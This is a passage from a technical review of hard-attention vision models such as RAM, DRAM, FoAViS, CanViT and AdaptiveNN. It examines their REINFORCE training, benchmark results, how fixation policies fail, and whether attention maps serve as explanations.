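For classification, Mnih and colleagues use a hybrid loss so that only the location network has to learn from the reward. The correct label of each training image is known, so the model doesn't need to discover it by trial and error. The cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct label, trains the classifier, and its gradients also train the core and glimpse networks. A possible drawback is that the location network receives a hidden state trained mainly for naming the digit,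 which may not be the best state for planning the next glimpse. Hara and colleagues instead let the REINFORCE gradient also train the layers shared between classifying and choosing locations.

Mnih and colleagues also trained RAM from reward alone to play a simple game in which a one-pixel ball falls down a 24 × 24 screen and the model moves a two-pixel paddle to catch it. The sharpest patch was only 6 × 6 pixels. The best trained model caught the ball about 85% of the time by tracking it near the bottom of the screen, although the reward depended only on the catch.

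A good baseline is harder to learn for photographs, because some are much easier than others. Hara and colleagues found this with an object detector that takes up to three glimpses. On an easy region, every sequence of glimpses may earn more reward than the baseline, and training then reinforces all of them, wherever the glimpses landed. They therefore ran eight sequences from the same starting region and rescaled the eight rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1, so each sequence was compared only with others from that region. The detection score was 58.1, compared with 57.8 for a moving-average baseline and 57.1 for a standard detector without glimpses. These differences are small.

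### How well RAM recognised digits

Mnih and colleagues tested RAM on ordinary handwritten digits of 28 × 28 pixels, giving it a single 8 × 8 patch per glimpse, which is too small to contain a whole digit. With one glimpse at a random location, the error rate was 42.85%. It fell to 6.27% with two glimpses, 2.7% with three and 1.29% with six, then rose to 1.47% with seven. A fully connected network that received the whole digit had an error rate of 1.35%. RAM can evidently combine partial views, but this test doesn't isolate the value of choosing locations well, because each extra glimpse also reveals more of the digit, and six patches can cover almost half of the image.

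In the harder test, each image had a digit at a random position on a larger background, with 8 × 8 fragments of other digits scattered around it. The smaller images had four fragments and the larger ones eight. Mnih and colleagues reported results in a June 2014 preprint and somewhat different results in the conference version later that year.

| Image size | Network | Error, preprint | Error, conference version |
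|---|---|---|---|
| 60 × 60 | Convolutional | 7.83% | 8.09% |
| 60 × 60 | RAM, 4 glimpses | 7.1% | 4.96% |
| 60 × 60 | RAM, 8 glimpses | 5.23% | 4.04% |
| 60 × 60 | RAM, 8 random glimpses | – | 14.4% |
| 100 × 100 | Convolutional | 16.51% | 14.35% |
| 100 × 100 | RAM, 4 glimpses | 14.95% | 9.41% |
| 100 × 100 | RAM, 8 glimpses | 10.83% | 8.11% |
| 100 × 100 | RAM, 8 random glimpses | – | 28.4% |

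In both versions, RAM with eight glimpses beat a convolutional network with about the same number of parameters. On the larger images, the preprint reports an error rate of 10.83% for RAM and 16.51% for the convolutional network. Mnih and colleagues suggest that attention helps with clutter because the model can avoid looking at it.

The convolutional network was weak, however. It had a single convolutional layer, with eight filters according to the table captions and sixteen according to the text, followed by one fully connected layer. For the larger images, Mnih and colleagues cut the fully connected layer from 256 units to 86 to keep the parameter counts similar. An anonymous conference reviewer objected that neither the convolutional nor the fully connected baselines represented what such networks could achieve. The researchers replied that they had matched the networks by size to make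 the comparison fair, and that their baselines did about as well on plain digits as comparable published networks.

The reply is reasonable but limited, because matching the number of parameters doesn't make a shallow convolutional network a good one. A year later, Jaderberg and colleagues trained a convolutional network with two pooling layers, which make a network less sensitive to small shifts, on 60 × 60 cluttered digits. Its error rate was 3.5%, lower than that of either version of RAM. They generated their own images, so the comparison is only approximate, but it suggests that much of RAM's advantage came from being compared with a weak convolutional network.

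The rows with random glimpses are better evidence for the learned policy because this comparison does not depend on the strength of any convolutional network. Mnih and colleagues trained RAM with eight glimpses at uniformly random locations. In the conference version of the paper, its error rate was more than three times that of the learned policy on both image sizes, and four learned glimpses were far better than eight random ones. This shows that RAM could learn useful locations from a signal that indicated only "right" or "wrong".

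RAM also needs little extra computation for larger images. In their reply to the reviewers, Mnih and colleagues reported that going from 60 × 60 to 100 × 100 pixels multiplied the convolutional network's running time by 2.33, but RAM's by only 1.11. They attributed RAM's increase to how their program resized the images.

### Two recurrent layers and a coarse view

RAM takes its first glimpse at a random place, which may contain nothing useful. *Multiple Object Recognition with Visual Attention* (Ba, Mnih and Kavukcuoglu, 2014) describes a deep recurrent attention model (DRAM) that starts with a small, blurred copy of the whole image. A convolutional network turns the copy into a vector, which the model uses to choose the first location.

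The coarse copy creates a shortcut. If the classifier could use it, the model might learn to guess the label from the blur and never learn to take useful glimpses. Ba and colleagues prevent this with two recurrent layers, both LSTMs:

r¹_n = LSTM(g_n, r¹_{n−1}),
r²_n = LSTM(r¹_n, r²_{n−1}).

The lower layer, r¹, starts at zero and receives the glimpses, and the classifier uses only this layer. The upper layer, r², starts from the vector for the coarse copy and determines the glimpse locations. Information passes from the lower layer to the upper one but not back. The coarse copy can therefore affect the label only through the choice of glimpses, although each glimpse's coordinates also enter the lower layer and could carry a little information about the coarse copy.

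Ba and colleagues tested the coarse view on 100 × 100 images containing two digits and distracting noise. The model had four glimpses to identify the pair. RAM's error rate was 9%, and DRAM's was 7% without the coarse view and 5% with it. In another task, the model had to output the sum of two digits on an empty background. The glimpses alternated between the digits, a quite different pattern from the one the same architecture learned for naming the pair. The fixation policy therefore depended on the task as well as the kind of image.

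They derive the learning rule from the probability of the correct label y. With the image left out of the notation, this probability is an average over sequences of locations, and its logarithm has a lower bound:

log p(y) = log Σ_s p(s)p(y | s) ≥ Σ_s p(s) log p(y | s).

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. Researchers call the right-hand side a variational lower bound, and they maximise it because samples give a simple estimate of its gradient:

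∇log p(y | s) + log p(y | s) ∇log p(s).

The first term is the classifier's gradient, computed by ordinary backpropagation given the sampled glimpses. The second is the REINFORCE gradient, with log p(y | s) as the reward.

The log-probability of the correct label has no lower limit as a reward. If the sampled glimpses miss the object and the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001, the reward is −9.2, compared with −0.7 for a probability of 0.5. A few such samples can therefore produce very large updates. Ba and colleagues instead use RAM's reward of 1 or 0 and subtract a baseline that the model learns to predict from the upper layer. If the baseline is between 0 and 1, the difference that scales each update stays between −1 and 1.

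For images with several objects, the model names them in order, and Ba and colleagues make the reward proportional to the number of correct labels so far. They ignore everything after the first mistake, which they describe as crucial for good performance. This probably helps because later glimpses may start from the wrong place after an early error, so their rewards are a poor measure of whether those glimpses were well chosen.

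The main test was reading house numbers from street photographs. The model took three glimpses per digit and stopped when it predicted an end symbol. On tight crops of 54 × 54 pixels, a single DRAM misread 5.1% of the numbers, compared with 3.96% for the best published convolutional network. Ba and colleagues then ran the model several times per image, sampling new locations each time, and averaged the predictions, which lowered the error rate to 4.4%. Adding a second model that read from right to left lowered it to 3.9%.

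On tight crops, DRAM barely beat the convolutional network, and only with two models and repeated runs. An averaged prediction also comes from several scanpaths, which makes it harder to present any one of them as the reason for the answer.

DRAM's advantage was clearer on looser crops of 110 × 110 pixels. Ba and colleagues retrained their own ten-layer convolutional network on these images, and it misread 5.6% of the numbers. A single DRAM misread 5.1% after brief further training, and the pair of DRAMs misread 4.46%. A single DRAM needed at most 0.2 billion arithmetic operations per image, whatever the crop size. The convolutional network needed 2.1 billion for the tight crops and 8.5 billion for the loose ones.

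### Hard attention for captions

The hard-attention captioning network of Xu and colleagues has the same encoder, scores and attention weights as the soft version. At word t, however, it randomly selects a single region, choosing region i with probability equal to its attention weight α_ti, and passes on only that region's feature. If regions 10 and 11 have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the network uses region 10 50% of the time and region 11 30% of the time.

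Drawing one region saves little computation in this design, because the encoder has already processed the whole photograph and the network must still score all 196 regions. It also makes training noisier. Xu and colleagues maximise the same kind of lower bound as DRAM, with the whole caption in place of the label, and they keep the log-probability as the reward. If the network gives each word of a ten-word caption a probability of 0.2, the reward is about −16. All ten sampled regions share that reward, so the region drawn for "dog" gets no separate credit for making "dog" more likely.

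Their baseline is a moving average of the rewards for recent batches of training captions:

b_k = 0.9 b_{k−1} + 0.1 log p(y | s_k),

where s_k stands for the regions sampled for batch k. If the average is −16 and a caption scores −14, the log-probability gradients of all its regions are multiplied by +2. This removes the part of the reward that is common to all captions and spares the network from having to learn a baseline. But the moving average doesn't depend on the photograph, so it can't separate a good choice of regions from an easy photograph. Hara and colleagues met the same difficulty in object detection.

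Xu and colleagues also reward the network for attention weights with high entropy, −Σ_i α_i log α_i. The entropy is 0 when one region has all the weight and about 5.28 when all 196 regions have equal weights. They describe this term as a way to reduce the gradient's variance. It also keeps the network from settling on one region too early, which matters because the network gets no reward from regions it never samples.

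Finally, "Show, Attend and Tell" replaces the sampled region with its expected value with probability 0.5 for each image, so the LSTM receives a weighted average exactly as in soft attention. In those cases, the gradient contains no noise from sampling. The trained network is therefore less purely "hard" than its name suggests, because it learned partly from weighted averages.

These noise-reducing measures evidently worked well enough for hard attention to roughly match soft attention on Flickr30k, a collection of about 30,000 captioned photographs. Hard attention scored 19.9 on BLEU-4 and 18.46 on METEOR, while soft attention scored 19.1 and 18.49. Xu and colleagues report no scores for hard attention without the measures, so we cannot tell how much each one contributed.

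### An inference network that knows the answer

Some of the noise comes from the lower bound itself. Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models*, consider two sequences of glimpses that both miss the object, one giving the correct label a probability of 0.01 and the other 0.02. The two are equally bad for practical purposes, but because the bound averages logarithms, going from 0.01 to 0.02 counts as much as going from 0.5 to 1. Training the classifier on this bound also gives every sampled sequence the same weight, so the classifier spends much of its early training on glimpses that contain no evidence.

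Ba and colleagues work with the log-probability of the correct label directly. Its gradient is

∇log p(y) = Σ_s p(s | y)[∇log p(y | s) + ∇log p(s)].

The weight p(s | y) is the posterior probability of a sequence, meaning how probable it is that the model took these glimpses, given that it produced the correct label. Useful sequences have large weights and useless ones have small weights. Computing the posterior exactly would require trying every sequence, so Ba and colleagues estimate it by importance sampling. They draw a few sequences from some proposal distribution q, give each the weight

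w = p(s)p(y | s)/q(s | y),

and rescale the weights to sum to one.

If the proposals come from the fixation policy, q equals p(s) and each weight is proportional to p(y | s). Suppose the correct label has probability 0.9 under one sampled sequence and 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 under four others. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are about 0.95, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. The sequence that found the object dominates the update, and the differences among the other four hardly affect it.

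Early in training, though, all five samples may miss. Ba and colleagues therefore add an inference network that proposes glimpses during training and receives the correct label as an input. Given the label 7, for example, it can learn to propose glimpses that would reveal the 7. Dividing by q in the weight corrects for the label's influence on the proposals. If the inference network proposes a sequence ten times as often as the fixation policy would, that sequence's weight before rescaling is a tenth of what it would otherwise be. The inference network learns to match the posterior from the same samples and weights. The model doesn't need it at test time, when no label is available.

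The method also has its own baseline, which Ba and colleagues call a control variate. When the fixation policy generates the proposals, the method subtracts 1/5 from each of the five weights before updating the policy. In the example above, this leaves the useful sequence with a weight of about 0.75 and the four misses with weights of about −0.18 or −0.19. As in the detector of Hara and colleagues, each sequence is compared only with others from the same image, so sequences from an easy image gain no advantage.

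They tested these components on digits of varying size, placed at random in 100 × 100 images. The model took four glimpses and chose the scale and location of each. The table shows error rates after ten million updates with five samples each.

| | Lower bound | Importance weights | Importance weights and inference network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without control variates | 3.11% | 4.23% | 2.59% |
| With control variates | 1.81% | 1.85% | 1.62% |

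The control variates made the largest difference, lowering the older method's error rate from 3.11% to 1.81%. The importance weights alone raised the error rate. Adding both the importance weights and the inference network to the control variates lowered it by only about another 0.2 percentage points. Ba and colleagues therefore claim faster training rather than much better final accuracy.

The new method also depended less on techniques that encourage exploration, such as the entropy term. Without them, the older method soon used a single glimpse scale for all images, while the new method kept using several.

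On Flickr8k captions, the two methods scored similarly. Wake-sleep training scored 17.8 on BLEU-4 against 17.2 for the lower bound, but 61.1 against 62.3 on BLEU-1, which counts single words. The inference network for captions received the preceding word of the human caption at each glimpse, and the training loss fell faster over the first 10,000 updates.

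## Do learned glimpses go to the informative regions?

On cluttered digits, RAM made far fewer errors than the same architecture trained on random glimpses. Both networks took the same number of glimpses, but they differed in where they looked during the test and in which crops they learned to recognise during training. RAM may have become better at reading digits because it spent its training looking at them. To test whether the chosen locations are themselves informative, researchers have to change the locations while keeping the rest of the network the same.

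### Swapping the locations

Suppose a network takes four glimpses of the street photograph and correctly answers "dog". It might have succeeded because four glimpses reveal much of any image, because its encoder is good, because the glimpses were well spread out, or because they landed on the dog. Running the same network with other locations helps separate these possibilities. Random locations control for the number of glimpses, and a fixed pattern controls for their spread. Repeated glimpses at the centre control for photographers' habit of putting the subject in the middle. Locations from a saliency map show whether conspicuous or strongly activated regions would have worked as well.

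The swap can mislead, though, because a network may do badly with unfamiliar locations even if they are informative. Choi, Kim and Kim (2025), in *MambaEye*, trained a recurrent network on 16 × 16 pixel patches from random positions and then tested it on 4,096 patches per image. On 512 × 512 pixel images, its accuracy was 75.0% with random patches and 38.9% with patches taken row by row. The scan covered the whole image several times over, so missing information can't explain the drop. The network had never learned to combine patches that arrived in that order.

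A network trained on random locations is a reasonable way to compare other policies, because its training didn't favour any of them. Hassler and colleagues include this test in their study of FoAViS, along with most of the other controls.

### How FoAViS chooses a location

FoAViS samples each glimpse on rings around the fixation point. If a pixel lies x to the right of that point and y below it, its position in the glimpse depends on

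ρ = log √(x² + y²)

and on its angle around the point. The model samples the image at 64 evenly spaced values of ρ and 64 angles, which gives 4,096 numbers per colour channel. Equal steps in ρ multiply the distance by a constant, so the rings get further apart towards the periphery. In a 224 × 224 image, neighbouring samples are about one pixel apart at a distance of 11 pixels from the fixation point and about nine pixels apart at a distance of 100. Even a glimpse at the very edge contains some coarse samples from the opposite side.

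A convolutional encoder computes features from the glimpse. FoAViS then reverses the log-polar transformation and places the features on a 64 × 64 grid aligned with the image. Each grid cell has its own LSTM state, though all cells share weights. This memory is therefore a map of the image, unlike RAM's hidden state. The cell over the telephone box stores what the model has gathered about that spot, whether from a glimpse centred there or from the blurred edge of a glimpse elsewhere.

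The fixation policy is a small convolutional network that scores each cell of the memory. A softmax turns the 4,096 scores into probabilities for the next fixation. A separate small network uses the same memory to predict the label or assign a class to every pixel.

The first glimpse is always at the centre, and the policy chooses three more. Hassler and colleagues reward each choice by the amount it reduced the loss:

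r_t = L_t − L_{t+1},

where L_t is the cross-entropy after glimpse t. If a glimpse raises the probability of the correct label from 0.1 to 0.5, its reward is 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61. Unlike RAM's shared final reward, this one credits each glimpse separately. Later glimpses usually reduce the loss less than early ones, so Hassler and colleagues also rescale the rewards at each step to have mean 0 and variance 1 across the batch.

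### What the learned locations add

The clearest case is a set of 224 × 224 images with one handwritten digit among five letters. The digit covers about 1.6% of the image, and nothing else contains evidence for the label. With four glimpses, FoAViS was right 99.4% of the time when it learned its own policy and 90.6% of the time when it trained and tested on random locations. Hassler and colleagues then fed the learned policy's fixations to a network trained on random locations, without retraining it. Its accuracy rose from 90.5% to 98.3%, so nearly all of the advantage came from the locations.

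On photographs, the advantage is smaller and has several sources. The table shows results for ImageNet classification and for two segmentation datasets, ADE20K and COCO-Stuff, where the model labels every pixel. The segmentation score, mIoU, is the overlap between the predicted and true areas for each class divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. All values are percentages. The column headings "random" and "policy" refer to how the network was trained. Every row uses four glimpses unless it gives another number.

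| Locations at test time | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, policy | ADE20K, random | ADE20K, policy | COCO-Stuff, random | COCO-Stuff, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.7 | 63.3 | 21.8 | 21.7 | 23.2 | 23.4 |
| Fixed triangle | 65.0 | 65.3 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 24.2 | 24.5 |
| Four quadrants, 5 glimpses | 65.9 | 66.1 | 23.1 | 23.4 | 24.8 | 25.2 |
| Saliency, no returns | 65.6 | 66.7 | – | – | – | – |
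| Uncertainty, no returns | – | – | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Policy learned on that dataset | 66.3 | 68.5 | 22.8 | 24.3 | 24.1 | 24.9 |

On ImageNet, learning a policy raised accuracy from 63.7% to 68.5%, a gain of 4.8 percentage points. Giving the learned locations to the network trained on random ones raised its accuracy to 66.3%, so the locations alone account for 2.6 of those points. Using the same triangle of points around the centre for every photograph achieves half of that 2.6-point gain, so only the remaining 1.3 points depend on how the policy responds to the individual image.

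The other 2.2 points appear only if the network was trained together with the policy. Hassler and colleagues suggest that such a network learns from more informative crops, or that its memory learns to combine glimpses of meaningful places. The network has become good at processing the glimpses its own policy selects, but its encoder doesn't seem to be better in general. With random locations, it scored 63.3%, slightly below the network trained with random locations.

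The policy is also specific to its task, at least for classification. With the policy learned on ADE20K, the random-trained ImageNet network reached 64.7% accuracy, about the same as with the triangle.

The evidence that learned glimpses go to informative regions is weaker for segmentation. The random-trained networks did about as well with the triangle as with the learned policy. On COCO-Stuff, even the policy-trained network did slightly better with one glimpse per quadrant, though that pattern uses an extra glimpse. This makes sense because a model that must label every pixel needs information from the whole image, so a good policy may not be able to do much more than spread its glimpses out.

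Hassler and colleagues also ran the trained models for up to twenty glimpses and found that random locations gradually caught up with learned ones on every dataset. A comparable network that received the whole image at once, shrunk to the same number of pixels as four glimpses, did better than FoAViS on all three photograph datasets, scoring 70.5% on ImageNet.

### Guidance from a saliency map

Hassler and colleagues compute the saliency in the table by averaging the activations in a late layer of the classifier, and the model looks where the average is highest. This differs from the conspicuousness that Itti and colleagues compute. When the model was free to return to earlier fixations, this method was no better than random on the random-trained network, at 63.7%. Accuracy rose to 65.6% when they barred the model from returning to within a quarter of the image width of an earlier fixation.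 So the map was useful for ranking places the model hadn't yet examined, but without this rule the model kept returning to places it had already seen.

Some models build a saliency map into the policy. Welleck, Mao and colleagues presented one at NeurIPS 2017 that moves through the salient regions of an image in sequence and takes further glimpses inside each. Its output is a multiset, a collection of labels that can contain repeats, such as two dogs and a bicycle. Training uses reinforcement learning and accepts the labels in any order, so the model can start with whichever object it finds first.

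A saliency map makes the search easier because the policy has to compare a few candidate positions instead of thousands. It also limits what the policy can learn. If the map highlights an orange telephone box but not a brown dog, the policy can't learn to look at the dog, whatever the reward.

### Comparison with human scanpaths

Hassler and colleagues also compared FoAViS with MIT1003, a collection of eye movements recorded while people viewed photographs. They looked at the statistics of saccades, the jumps from one fixation to the next.

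People and the models trained on photographs both made more horizontal and vertical saccades than diagonal ones. The models trained on scattered digits showed no such preference, so the layout of natural scenes is the likely cause. People and the photograph-trained models also reversed direction often, but this is weaker evidence of a shared strategy because a gaze that reaches the edge of an image has to turn back.

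People, however, made consistently shorter saccades than the models and stayed closer to the centre. They also tended to follow a long saccade with a short one, as if moving to a new area and then exploring it. The models showed this pattern no more than random fixations did. Hassler and colleagues point out that human eye movements have limitations that their model lacks. For example, a long saccade takes more time and lands less accurately.

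On the three photograph datasets, the policy's score for a location rose until the model looked there, dropped sharply and then partly recovered. This resembles human inhibition of return. Itti and colleagues had to program that behavior by hand, but here it emerged without any term in the training objective to encourage it. The policy presumably learned it because a second look at the same place rarely reduces the loss much.

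These comparisons use averages over many images, so a model could match every average and still select the bicycle in a photograph where people look at the dog.

### Learning from random glimpses

Berreby, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CanViT*, first trained a model only to extract information from whatever glimpses it receives, not to choose their locations. CanViT is a transformer with a recurrent memory called the canvas, a grid of vectors covering the scene. Each glimpse is a 128 × 128 pixel crop that can show anything from the whole image to 0.25% of its area. While processing a glimpse, the network repeatedly reads from the canvas and writes to it, so earlier glimpses can affect how it processes the current one.

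CanViT is pretrained on sequences of random length, with glimpses at random locations and zoom levels. After each glimpse, it has to predict the features that DINOv3, a strong vision model trained without labels, computes from the whole high-resolution image, including the features of places it hasn't seen. Pretraining used 13.2 million images and about a billion glimpses.

CanViT reached 45.9% mIoU on ADE20K with its weights frozen and only a linear classifier trained on top, compared with 27.6% for the best earlier active-vision model. It reached 38.5% with a single zoomed-out glimpse, using a twentieth of the earlier model's computation. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model scored 84.5%, compared with 82.2% for the previous best.

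Berreby and colleagues conclude that perception, rather than the choice of viewpoint, had been the bottleneck on ADE20K, because CanViT outperformed its predecessors even with a viewing order that was worse than random. This convincingly explains the gap between CanViT and those predecessors, although the gap also reflects the strength of DINOv3, which they did not learn from. Location could still matter. The published systems differ in their encoders, pretraining and image sizes, so comparing their scores doesn't show how much a viewing policy adds.

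The comparisons within CanViT are more useful for that. Berreby and colleagues tried an order that starts with the whole scene and moves to smaller and smaller tiles, and then tried the reverse. Both orders cover the same views after 21 glimpses, but starting with the coarse ones gave a higher peak accuracy. When they showed the model the same zoomed-out view repeatedly, accuracy rose at first and then fell. Some of the improvement over a sequence of glimpses can therefore come from extra processing, without any new information from the image.

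Finally, they trained policies on top of the frozen model, using only 640,000 glimpses. On ADE20K, the policies trained with Q-learning, which learns to predict the reward for each possible choice, beat every hand-designed order from the second glimpse to the fifth. So even a model that learned from random glimpses can benefit from a learned policy when it can take only a few glimpses.

Berreby and colleagues argue that with perfect vision and memory, a naive policy would eventually match a clever one, because both would cover everything that matters. The narrowing gap in FoAViS fits this argument. Neither study tests whether training a model as strong as CanViT together with its policy, as in FoAViS, would improve it further.

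### From digits to ImageNet

For several years after RAM, hard attention worked mainly on digits and other simple images. Training a policy from scratch on ImageNet is difficult because poorly placed glimpses give the classifier little to learn from, and a poor classifier is almost always wrong wherever the policy looks. With 1,000 classes, a random guess is right about once in a thousand attempts, so a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise gives the policy hardly any information about where to look.

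Elsayed, Kornblith and Le got around this in Saccader (2019) by pretraining the policy. They first trained a network to classify images from local patches. For each training image, they ranked locations by how strongly each patch supported the correct label, and taught the policy to visit the top locations in that order. They then used REINFORCE to adjust the policy while the classifier continued to learn. The procedure needs only class labels.

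Saccader reached 75.0% accuracy on ImageNet with six glimpses. Its developers also trained DRAM on the same dataset, and DRAM reached 67.5% with eight. According to Hassler and colleagues, Saccader's six patches cover 29.5% of the image, and only those patches reach the classifier. But Saccader, like DRAM, chooses its patches from a view of the whole image, so the rest of the image can still affect the answer.

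*Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general system, AdaptiveNN. It first quickly processes a shrunken copy of the whole image. A policy network then selects a small patch at full resolution, a larger network processes the patch, and the model updates its internal representation. A value network predicts how much processing more patches would help. If the prediction is at or below a threshold, the model stops and answers. Operators can change the threshold to save computation without retraining.

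As in DRAM, the gradient of the expected loss has an ordinary part and a REINFORCE part. Leaving out a weight for how often training sequences end at each step, the REINFORCE part multiplies the log-probability gradient of fixation t by

G_t = Σ_{k≥t} γ^{k−t}(L_{k−1} − L_k),

where L_k is the loss after fixation k, L₀ is the loss after the glance, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The value network learns to predict G_t, and its prediction also serves as the baseline.

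Suppose the loss is 2.3 after the glance, 2.1 after the first fixation and 0.7 after the second. With γ = 0, the first fixation gets credit only for its own improvement, 0.2. With γ = 1, it also gets full credit for the second improvement, for a total of 1.6, and with γ = 0.5 it gets 0.9. The choice of γ matters when one region shows where to look next. In Larochelle and Hinton's task, the central symbol only indicated where to find the bar, so with γ = 0 a glimpse of the symbol would get almost no credit.

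On ImageNet, however, the short-sighted rule did better in a test by Hassler and colleagues. They trained policies on a frozen network, rewarding either each fixation's own improvement (the short-sighted rule) or only the final loss. With the four glimpses used in training, accuracy was 65.9% for the short-sighted policy, 65.3% for the final-loss policy and 63.5% for random locations. With ten glimpses, the short-sighted policy reached 66.6%, but the final-loss policy fell to 64.2%, below the 65.8% for random locations.

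Wang and colleagues report that AdaptiveNN greatly reduces computation. DeiT-S, a standard transformer, reached its best ImageNet accuracy, 81.6%, with 15.5 billion operations per image. AdaptiveNN matched that accuracy using the same type of network with 2.86 billion, a 5.4-fold reduction. With ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the reduction was 3.6-fold at 79.1% accuracy. They report a 28-fold reduction for recognising signs in road scenes, where the relevant object is usually small.

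These figures compare AdaptiveNN with the ordinary networks at their most compute-intensive settings. They also combine the effects of a low-computation first glance, early stopping and well-chosen locations, so we can't tell from them how much the locations contribute. A network can also use little computation and still process much of the image. Hassler and colleagues calculate that AdaptiveNN's best ImageNet result used about 63% as many pixels as its full input contained, counting the glance.

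Chest X-rays provide more direct evidence. Wang and colleagues trained AdaptiveNN to detect pneumonia using only whole-image labels, and report that its fixations located the lung lesions, in agreement with clinicians. As in the digit test, people who know the right answer can say where the evidence is.

### How a fixation policy fails

A policy can learn to look only at the centre of the image. This would be easy to learn on ImageNet, where the subject is often in the middle and a single central glimpse gives FoAViS 58.8% accuracy. Averaged over many photographs, such a policy's fixations would form a single spot. FoAViS's ImageNet fixations instead formed a ring around the centre, and its accuracy rose by almost ten points over the three glimpses after the first.

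A policy can put nearly all its probability on one location without being stuck in this way. The FoAViS policies became very confident during training, but their preferred location still changed from image to image. It is therefore important to check how much the choices vary across images as well as how certain each choice is.

Other policies start well but then stop moving. On the scattered digits, FoAViS tended to keep fixating the same place from the third fixation onwards. This was usually harmless because it had found the digit. In one failure, the model first predicted 9, fixated the same location three times in a row and finally predicted 8. The probability it assigned to the correct digit never rose above 15%.

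A strong encoder could have the same effect for a different reason. If the first glimpse is enough to get the answer right, later glimpses can hardly reduce the loss, so every later location gets roughly the same reward and the policy has almost nothing to learn from. In one ADE20K photograph, FoAViS labelled at least 97% of the pixels correctly after every glimpse, and the later glimpses changed at most 2% of them. CanViT's ImageNet accuracy also levels off quickly. Both show conditions in which a policy could stop moving without losing accuracy, although neither is an example of a policy that did. A plot of accuracy after each glimpse would reveal this risk, because the remaining locations hardly matter where the curve is flat.

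More glimpses can even make a prediction worse. After its first glimpse of one ImageNet photograph, FoAViS gave the correct answer, "lion", a probability of 95%. With further glimpses, the probability fell to 32%, 23% and 2%, and the final answer was "grey fox". Hassler and colleagues picked this example because it was a failure, and on average each glimpse improved the predictions. A policy that finds informative regions on average can still choose misleading ones in a particular photograph.

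Training the policy sometimes damages the rest of the network. In FoAViS, the REINFORCE gradient normally trains only the policy's own layers. When Hassler and colleagues let it train the encoder and memory as well, as Hara and colleagues had done with the shared layers of their detector, ImageNet accuracy fell from 61.6% to 25.5% after 75 epochs. Accuracy was already low after the first, central glimpse, which the policy doesn't choose, so the training had damaged the network's ability to recognise what was there. The policy had still learned roughly where to look, since its fixations beat random ones by 1.4 points when given to an undamaged network trained on random locations.

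The damage seems to come from rare, very large gradients. Once the policy is almost certain about every choice, most samples produce almost no gradient, but an occasional unlikely choice produces a huge one. Keeping the policy less certain restored the lost accuracy on ImageNet and most of it on the segmentation datasets.

Policies can also differ between training runs. Hassler and colleagues trained three FoAViS models per dataset, changing only the random seed. Accuracy and average fixation maps were nearly the same across runs. To compare fixations on individual images, they gave two models the same image and fixation history, then measured the distance between the models' next fixations. For models trained on the same task, the average distance was at least 20% of the image width. In a 224-pixel image, 20% is about 45 pixels, or four times the radius of FoAViS's full-resolution region.

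The choices were still closer together than those of models trained on different tasks, so the policies had learned something in common. But many photographs seem to contain several regions that are about equally useful. One model might look at a dog's head and another at its paws, and either region could be enough to identify the dog. The head may therefore be informative even if a model never looks at it.

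## How are attention maps used as explanations?

Researchers can draw a network's attention as a heat map over the street photograph, or as a path from the telephone box to the dog. Either drawing can look like an explanation of why the network wrote "dog". People have read such drawings as explanations of captions, diagnoses, steering and game play, and have tested some of these readings much more thoroughly than others.

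### From weights to a picture

Xu and colleagues enlarged their 14 × 14 grid of weights by a factor of sixteen, to the size of the photograph, and then applied a Gaussian filter, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings.

Enlarging the grid turns each weight into a sharp-edged square, but a bright square on the dog's ear may represent a feature computed from the whole head. Smoothing blurs these edges, which is fair because the features have no such sharp borders, but it can also move the bright spot. Suppose a shop sign, a pedestrian and a bicycle fill three neighbouring cells in a row, with weights of 0.2, almost 0 and 0.2. If the filter's standard deviation is 16 pixels, the width of one cell, the centre of the pedestrian's cell will be about 9% brighter than the centres of the other two.

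The colour scale also affects how selective a map looks. If all 196 weights were equal, each would be about 0.005. A network with weights between 0.004 and 0.006 has hardly selected anything, but software that rescales every map to run from darkest to brightest will draw it as vividly as a map with one weight of 0.6. *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (Ramanishka, Das and colleagues, 2016) reports this problem in its own heat maps, where words such as "a" and "is" can appear to have a concentrated region only because of the rescaling.

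A map of the weights also leaves out the gate β, which scales the whole context vector. When β is 0.05, the context vector adds little at that step, but the map looks the same as it would if β were 1.

Drawing one map per word shows how the selection changes from word to word, which an average map would hide. But it also makes each word seem to depend only on its own map, although the hidden state still carries information from earlier steps. In one figure, Xu and colleagues underline a single word in each caption and show only that word's map, so a reader can't check whether the map for the preceding "a" looked the same.

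Hard attention is usually drawn as a scanpath, a series of points joined by lines. A scanpath preserves the order of the glimpses, which a heat map loses. But it tends to hide their size, so a point on a dog's nose suggests that the glimpse covered only the nose, even if the crop contained the whole dog. If the model samples its locations at random, the scanpath also shows only one of many paths the model might have taken to the same answer.

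### The case for reading attention directly

The argument for using attention as a built-in explanation is that the network itself uses the weights, so a region with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to the context vector. Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) built a game-playing agent around this idea in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. Everything the agent takes from the screen must pass through a narrow attention step, so they argue that the maps directly show what information it bases its actions on.

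Reading the attention weights also avoids having to choose among post-hoc methods, which have their own problems. Wood, Cole and Booth (2019) object in *NEURO-DRAM* that layer-wise relevance propagation, which other researchers had used on brain scans, has no unique way to trace a decision back to individual voxels (three-dimensional pixels). They also distrust methods that cover up parts of a scan, because some patients' brains have already lost tissue.

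Attention maps require no extra computation once the network has run, whereas explaining its output by masking 196 regions one at a time would take 196 further runs. The difference matters for self-driving cars, the application in Kim and Canny (2017), *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, because explanations must be produced as fast as the video arrives from the moving car.

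Mott and colleagues point out that blurring parts of the screen can't reveal when an agent's decision depends on something being absent, because blurring an empty patch changes little. An attention map can show the agent checking that patch.

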